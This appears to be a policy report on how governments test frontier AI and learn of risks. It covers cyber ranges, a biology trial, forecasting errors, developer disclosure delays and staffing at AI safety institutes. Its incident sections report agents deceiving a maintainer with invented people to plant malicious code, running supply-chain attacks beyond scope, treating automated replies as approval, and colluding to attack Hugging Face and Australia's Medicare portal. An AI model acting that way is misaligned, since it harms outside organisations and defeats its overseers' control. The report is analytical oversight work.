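UK AISI has published the fullest series of government test results on AI cyberattacks. Its test range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

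In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview had failed at Cooling Tower in April, but the institute said then that this might not show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts by the May count, up from 2 of 10 in the institute's first report, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered. These samples are so small that three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The improvement from the first Mythos version to the second could therefore be partly luck, though results on the second cyber range give some independent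 evidence that it is real.

The institute's estimate of the rate of progress changed quickly too. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks a model could complete at eight months. In February 2026 it cut this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A ministry that had planned around the November figure would have needed a new plan within three months, and arguably another by May.

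In July, a test of capability also revealed unsanctioned behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

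Nobody had designed the test to look for this. A general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff then read the transcripts. The institute admitted that it had not expected open internet access to lead agents to act against real people, and that errors in some task instructions had made the range look impossible to solve legitimately. The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled filters. His point about the set-up is fair, but the agents had no instruction to deceive anyone, and some behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

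UK AISI then used the incident to build a test. In September it put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, into a simulation where it could attack software outside its assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. It often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. The institute considers the main limitation of this finding to be that models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may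 behave differently as a result.

In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's safety documentation for the model. Both results may be correct, because a model could behave better than its predecessor in ordinary programming and worse on a hard hacking task with its filters off. Finishing an attack also takes skill, so part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to misbehave. A regulator who saw only one of the two tests could easily misjudge whether the new model was safer.

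The most striking result came on 1 December, in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has fairly strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research department (a hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use directly). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

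The same article lists reasons for caution. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The testers had turned off one important Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they still had no login details. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the Centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

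Irregular, a private tester, had reached a more moderate verdict on GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest. The two evaluations measured different things, so anyone who wanted a single answer on how dangerous the model was would have to decide which one looked more like the attack they feared.

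CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have published less on the newest American models. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2026, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek models when CAISI published its findings, so the evaluation could warn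 users but not keep the weights private.

UK AISI's posts on Mythos Preview don't say when its access began, so the table uses the nearest date available.

| Finding | How soon it came |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1, joint tests | Public 4 weeks and 2 weeks after release |
| DeepSeek V3.1, the newest of CAISI's three | Public about 6 weeks after release |
| Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | Public within about 3 weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 |
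| Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | Public 4 to 6 weeks after the same announcement |
| Unsanctioned actions in the 122 runs | Found on day 3 of the tests; OpenAI informed on day 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated supply-chain attacks | Tested before release; public about 3½ weeks after release began |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Tested before release; public 2 weeks after release |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | Public about 3 months after release |

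Officials can learn of a result before the public does. According to the TRT Haber news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, published in Turkish, the institute shared the Zero Energy findings with the Prime Minister before his speech on AI, which he gave the day before the findings were published. So the dates in the table are the latest dates by which a government could have known of the results.

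Twelve 15-hour test runs, done side by side, take less than a day. Building the range took five months, longer than the whole 140-day response in the earlier example. The institute had planned to use the range for several months, but the models solved it as soon as the institute tested them. A government that starts building a test when it first hears of a dangerous model will probably finish too late, so governments have to guess in advance which skills to test for and how hard to make the tasks.

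### The biology trial

Evidence on biological weapons accumulates more slowly. Written tests are quick, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. But making a weapon also takes practical skill, and the only good way to find out whether a chatbot helps unskilled people do laboratory work is to run a trial with many of them in a laboratory.

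*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

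The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have cut the chance of success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide mainly because the trial was small and each attempt either succeeded or failed, which gives little information per person. Only about nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%.

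The trial is partly reassuring, because it would almost certainly have shown an effect if mid-2025 models had made novices ten times as likely to succeed. But it can't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people try. The result is also in some tension with *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (a December 2025 press release from DSIT, the UK's science department), which said models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Models may well have helped some novices in this way, but the trial shows how hard it is to establish that they help on average.

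By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the laboratory work was six months old and developers had released newer models. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval but probably taken longer. A government that insists on the most trustworthy kind of evidence will always be regulating an earlier generation of models.

### How well experts foresaw the capabilities

If tests come late, governments may not be able to rely on experts to predict what the next models will do. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) about future AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI achieved this in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks,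 the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the specialists 24.6%.

Four questions is a small sample, and the errors are related, because someone who underestimates progress in general will be wrong on all of them. Still, the specialists did better than the generalists, and both groups erred in the same direction.

A later study by the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected a model to reach that level after 2030. The institute checked with the test's designers and found that a model released in April 2025 had probably already reached it.

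The experts had chosen a written test as their warning sign, but the laboratory trial that summer, with models from the same period, found no clear benefit to novices. Passing the test therefore does not show that the risk had quintupled by then. The experts seem to have expected AI to pass the test later than it did, or perhaps to have overestimated how much passing it would raise the risk.

Professional testers have made similar errors. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. A Romanian news report, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, says that AISI's staff had kept raising their forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than they predicted. The staff had seen most of the relevant results before anyone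 else in government.

### Whether developers can see any better

One objection to the pessimistic argument is that developers can't read a model's weights either, so opacity is a problem for them as well as for governments. OpenAI relied on the same general kind of tests as the government when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber risk. It reported that the model had built a full chain of attacks on a web browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. It also reported that the model had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain complete control of it.

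Developers and governments both struggle to interpret a model's weights. But developers can still learn more about the model because they can test every version during training, for as long as they like, and read all of its written reasoning. UK AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. Dangers that developers also miss still put the public at risk, because nobody is preparing for them.

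A better reply to the worry about opacity is that governments can regulate behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it. Medicines are the usual example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and regulators today approve a drug if trials show that it is safe and effective, even if its makers can't explain why. Similarly, a rule could forbid a company to publish the weights of any model that completes a range like Zero Energy, and an inspector could enforce it without knowing anything about the weights.

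This reply is strong when the test itself demonstrates the danger, as with a completed attack. It is weaker when the government needs assurance that a model won't do something, because that requires predicting its behaviour in situations outside the test. Drug trials can support such predictions because human bodies respond in broadly similar ways and a pill does not change between the trial and the pharmacy, but a model's behaviour can change with new instructions, new tools or more time to work, as the contrasting results on Astra illustrate. Understanding the mechanism behind that behaviour would help a lot, but nobody understands it well enough yet.

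### What testing can identify

Of the four things a government might need to recognise, testing is best at revealing capabilities. It can prove that a model has a capability, usually within weeks if a suitable test already exists, but not that it lacks one.

Tests can partly reveal a model's propensities. The September simulations measured one kind of misbehaviour fairly precisely, but only because the institute had found it by chance in July. AISI acknowledged in Help Net Security that a full assessment would also require finding failures that no earlier model had shown, and that how to do this is still an open question.

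Model testing reveals very little about threats. Zero Energy showed what two models could do from inside a simulated network with their safeguards off. It did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, whether an attacker could get hold of an unrestricted version, or how real defenders would respond. Intelligence agencies and network defenders know more about these questions than model testers do, so assessing threats requires information from all three groups.

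A test can detect only the incidents it causes. The July runs were nearly a serious one, and a volunteer maintainer's suspicion did more to prevent harm than anything in the evaluation's design.

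## What companies know before governments do

UK AISI had access to the models it tested only because their developers allowed it. Outsiders without such access must rely on what developers publish, which may be nothing for months before a release. This information gap between developers and governments leaves governments less time to respond to warning signs.

### What a developer sees and an outsider doesn't

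Developers test each version of a model during training and also keep records of what the model does. They now train models partly by having them attempt long tasks with real tools, and each attempt produces a transcript that staff could read if they had time.

By the time training and testing end, staff know which dangerous tasks the model nearly completed and which tests they meant to run but didn't. The developer then uses the model inside the company, before or without releasing it publicly. During this internal deployment, engineers who use the model to write code all day learn how much work it saves and how often it oversteps its instructions, both of which short tests measure poorly.

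On release day, outsiders get the finished model, with filters that refuse many of the requests that would reveal a dangerous skill, and the company's report on its own tests, though that report may be late. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Google, which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its models could do. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

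Governments also know things that companies don't. A company's chemists may not recognise that an answer about a weapon is dangerous if the relevant knowledge is classified, and the company can't see which foreign groups are trying to build one. This is why Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons security. A government that demands test results without offering its own expertise may get results that nobody has interpreted properly.

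### Why internal deployment matters for research acceleration

Most misuse requires somebody outside the company to get hold of the model, so a government that examines each model just before release will catch many of these problems in time. But a model can speed up AI research without any outside users. The developer's own researchers benefit from it, and outsiders can't see them using it or see the better training method or more capable successor that results.

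Suppose, using invented figures, that a company normally takes 180 days to build a new model and uses each one internally for 90 days before releasing it. It finishes model A on day 0, and A doubles the pace of its research, so model B is ready on day 90, the day A is released. If B doubles the pace again, model C is ready on day 135. A government agency that starts testing A on its release day and needs 45 days to produce an accurate report will also finish on day 135, when the company's newest model is two generations ahead of the one the agency tested.

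The pace might well not keep doubling, since however clever the researcher is, experiments need computing power and time. But the agency falls behind even if progress doesn't accelerate. If models' time horizons double every 89 to 131 days, as METR's recent figures suggest, a developer that keeps each model to itself for 90 days is 0.7 to 1 doubling ahead of what the public can test.

Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as chip purchases or more frequent releases, but these have other explanations. The direct evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. For Anthropic, the public evidence is a heavily redacted study by METR.

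In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In November, the commentator Zvi referred in *AI #195* to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests he thought the arrangement only partly fulfilled the promise.

Keeping a model inside the company limits who can misuse it, but the model can still harm people outside, because developers sometimes run internal models with internet access and fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Several of the incidents described below involved models run this way.

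### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that searches hard for problems and reports them can look worse than one that says nothing. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompts encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by its user. Egan and colleagues point out that later tests showed several other leading models sometimes did the same, but Anthropic had taken the blame.

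They also report that lawyers advised one developer, which they don't name, against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The lawyers were concerned that cooperation might lead to liability or regulation. The advice makes sense legally, since a company can't claim that it didn't know its model helps with nerve agents after the government has reported this to it. However, this is a second-hand account of one case, and a company can ignore its lawyers.

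A company might also worry about what a government will do with the information. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, as Bloomberg reported. Whatever the reasons for that decision, a developer has a motive to be vague about how capable its model is if it expects to lose foreign customers once officials find out.

A company with no wish to hide anything may still leave a government uninformed for weeks. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the company had waited to report a breach because it wanted to understand the facts first. He conceded that it would have been better to report partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. His explanation for the delay is plausible, because engineers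 dislike announcing things they might have to retract.

### Reasons to tell

Companies that cooperate with government institutes get skilled security work in return. They would otherwise have to pay for this work, and some of it depends on knowledge that no private contractor has. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that CAISI and UK AISI had found weaknesses in the defences that stop users from tricking their models into giving forbidden answers. Anthropic said the two institutes had also helped it improve its wider security.

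AI developers also have some reason to help governments prevent a disaster at any company, including a rival, because it could damage public trust in the whole industry. Egan and colleagues compare AI with early commercial aviation, whose leaders asked for federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly. They also point out that public support for nuclear power collapsed after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although the first killed nobody. But a company that discloses a problem bears the embarrassment alone and shares the benefit of preventing a disaster with its rivals, so each company would prefer the others to be candid.

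A reporting duty that applies to everyone would reduce this problem. Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome one, and this may be why. Stock-market rules may also help, since Anthropic floated its shares in November and listed companies have to tell investors about material risks, though they also have an incentive to play those risks down to protect their share price.

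Overall, the incentives favour silence unless a company expects other people to find out anyway. This is a problem for dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, which people outside the company are unlikely to discover.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, usually while trying to complete a task in training or testing. The dates below show how long each discovery took.

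| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected or the public knew | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations | From April | By 30 July | Public: 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it |
| An incident involving Google's Gemini | May | By September | Public: September | Google confirmed it; who found it is unclear |
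| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: 23 September | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public: 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents |

The Hugging Face attack was the largest of these. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Despite this scale, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and told the public about it four days before OpenAI concluded that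 its own agents were probably responsible. The information gap would lead one to expect OpenAI to notice before the victim did.

The three breaches by Anthropic's models involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the breaches between three and four months after the earliest one. For Gemini, the delay was between three and five months.

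### The Medicare breach, step by step

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

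OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the breaches happened during internal training and evaluation. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, wasn't intended for release, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

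The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach 96 days after it happened. Those days divide up as follows, in Australian time.

- For about 54 days, until 12 August, OpenAI had the records but hadn't noticed the breach in them.
- For the next 29 days, OpenAI's security team knew and the Australian government didn't.
- For 9 days after OpenAI's email of 10 September, Services Australia had the information, but the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not.
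- For the last 4 days, senior officials knew and the public didn't.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government (or 84, if counted from the US date to the Australian one). More than half of that time passed before the company knew, so a law requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened the delay by at most 29 days. To find out sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better.

In August, OpenAI introduced an automated monitor that raises an alarm about suspicious behaviour, and the model's work pauses unless a specialist checks the alarm within 30 minutes, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026). If the monitor works, it could cut detection time from weeks to minutes. But according to the same report, each step an agent takes may look normal, with the problem becoming visible only when somebody examines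 the whole sequence.

The delay inside the Australian government was partly OpenAI's fault. The company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public at 2.42 am, and staff first saw the message in a routine check almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the country's home affairs minister has since said attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, down from around two and a half years. If that's right, the email sat unread for more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed.

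OpenAI had other chances to disclose the breach. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about three weeks after the company's security team had documented it and about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

The government was not fully open with the public either. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government commissioned a rapid review of the incident and accepted all 18 recommendations in November, including one to consider mandatory reporting, but did not release the review's findings. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

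### What the delays suggest, and how far to trust them

The earlier example of the cyberattack model allowed 30 days for detection and 15 for reporting, and the government finished 40 days early. With the Medicare figures of 54 and 29 days instead, the total rises from 140 days to 178, and the government finishes with two days to spare. If another 9 days pass before the information reaches anyone who can act on it, the order takes effect a week after the weights are public. So delays like those in 2026 could cause a government to act too late, even if it already has the powers it needs.

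A company might move faster if it thought lives were at stake. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor. OpenAI's security staff may have treated it as a routine software weakness, for which a month's delay is not unusual. But a company that found something alarming might delay longer, because its legal exposure would be greater. Four incidents are too few to show which is more likely.

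The victim of a break-in has a chance of discovering it because it leaves traces on the victim's computers. If a model becomes able to attack a power grid but has not used that ability, there is nothing for anyone outside the company to find. The delays for dangerous capabilities could therefore be longer than in the example. They could also be shorter, because developers deliberately test for those capabilities, whereas they were not looking for agents entering government websites.

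The biggest problem is the cases missing from the table. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything in 83 days, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's review goes back only to November 2025.

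The table omits incidents that nobody has found yet, and their delays are still growing, so the delays it lists are probably shorter than the true average. It also over-represents companies that search for incidents and disclose them. A developer that never reviewed its records would have no entries, but that would not mean its models behave better.

Other developers may conclude from the Medicare case that it is safer to keep quiet about a breach. OpenAI reported one that the victim had missed, then faced a parliamentary inquiry, calls for legal action and bad headlines around the world. But much of the anger seems to have been about the delay. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by how long OpenAI had taken to tell his government, and an email to the right people in mid-August would have spared the company a good deal of the anger. This argument for prompt reporting will persuade only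 companies that expect somebody to find out eventually.

### How UK AISI lost its early access

Voluntary sharing can also stop for reasons unrelated to the company's incentives. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security, and a British official confirmed it the next day. The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners.

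Anthropic had already held back one model, Mythos 5.1, making it available only to a set of US organisations. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises press reports that the institute would not get access to these new models.

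A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the many American models that UK AISI had tested before release, unless the US had always tested first and the request only enforced that sequence more strictly. Either way, British officials had no legal way to object.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would again be able to test models before release. By 1 December UK AISI had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least OpenAI was sharing again.

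Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report. They conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, because it depends on the companies' goodwill and only legislation could change that. Narayan seemed to partly agree. He was confident about the new arrangement, but he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

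The request was meant to let American agencies see the models first, so the dispute did not leave every government ignorant. But Britain would benefit only if US officials shared what they found, and their priority was to secure American systems. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute's staff could test the public version like any other customer, so they lost only the days before release. They could not test Mythos 5.1 at all, because it was not on sale in Britain.

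## Expertise and staff in public bodies

Early access to a model is useful to a government only if it employs people who can work out what the model's behaviour means. The argument's fourth premise is that governments have too few such people. This is true of some governments, but a public body with excellent staff can also fail if nobody has to listen to them.

### Expertise, capacity and authority

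Expertise means having people who can judge technical claims, such as a developer's claim that ten failed attacks show that a model is harmless. Capacity means having enough of those people, with enough computing power, to do the work in the time available. Authority is the legal power to demand information and act on it.

CAISI has expertise but little authority. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier that year, CAISI had apparently run its own tests a few days before. The tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet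 members and business leaders. Neither federal officials nor frontier developers are legally required to listen to CAISI.

The EU AI Office has enforcement powers but is short of staff and technical knowledge. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. The unit that holds them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official gave slightly different numbers: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

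The office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In some requests, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about their training data. A small team can easily send that many requests, but checking the answers is much more work.

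UK AISI has expertise and considerable capacity, but the dispute over early access showed that it cannot compel developers to let it examine a model.

### Budgets, staff and pay

In November 2025, Egan and colleagues put CAISI's funding at $10 million to $20 million a year, compared with $88 million for UK AISI, and recommended raising it to $59.2 million. The 2026 figures are similar.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
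|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million a year from a loan | £66 million a year (about $88 million), plus £120 million announced in October | A share of the EU budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's number | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | 145, of whom 38 work in the AI safety team |
| Specialist pay | Below private-sector pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | EU pay scales |
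| Legal standing | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Powers under the AI Act |

CAISI's regular funding of $10 million was the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, and press comparisons with Britain differ depending on whether they count it. UK AISI has almost nine times CAISI's regular funding, but just under six times its funding when the loan is included.

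If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads (a guess), $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte told a hearing in July that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million. He had proposed an amendment for that sum in committee but withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule capped what the committee could authorise at $20 million.

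The AI Security Institute's website lists an annual budget of £66 million and priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million but not how many years it covers. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about 45% if spread evenly over four.

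The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article, says that the work will probably take more than 150 people and that recruitment is slow, largely because rigid EU pay scales compete badly with AI salaries. It gives no pay figures, so the size of the gap is unclear.

### CAISI's leadership in 2026

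CAISI lost two directors between April and July. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, stayed for three months. On 21 July, Bennet (2026) reported his resignation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

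CAISI still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise CAISI's findings or soften them to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money, which is possible, since it had little influence before.

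The turnover doesn't seem to have stopped the technical work. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. But in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If CAISI finds a danger and cannot publish it, legislators and state governments may not know to act on it. One director lasted four days, which may also discourage experts from taking jobs at CAISI.

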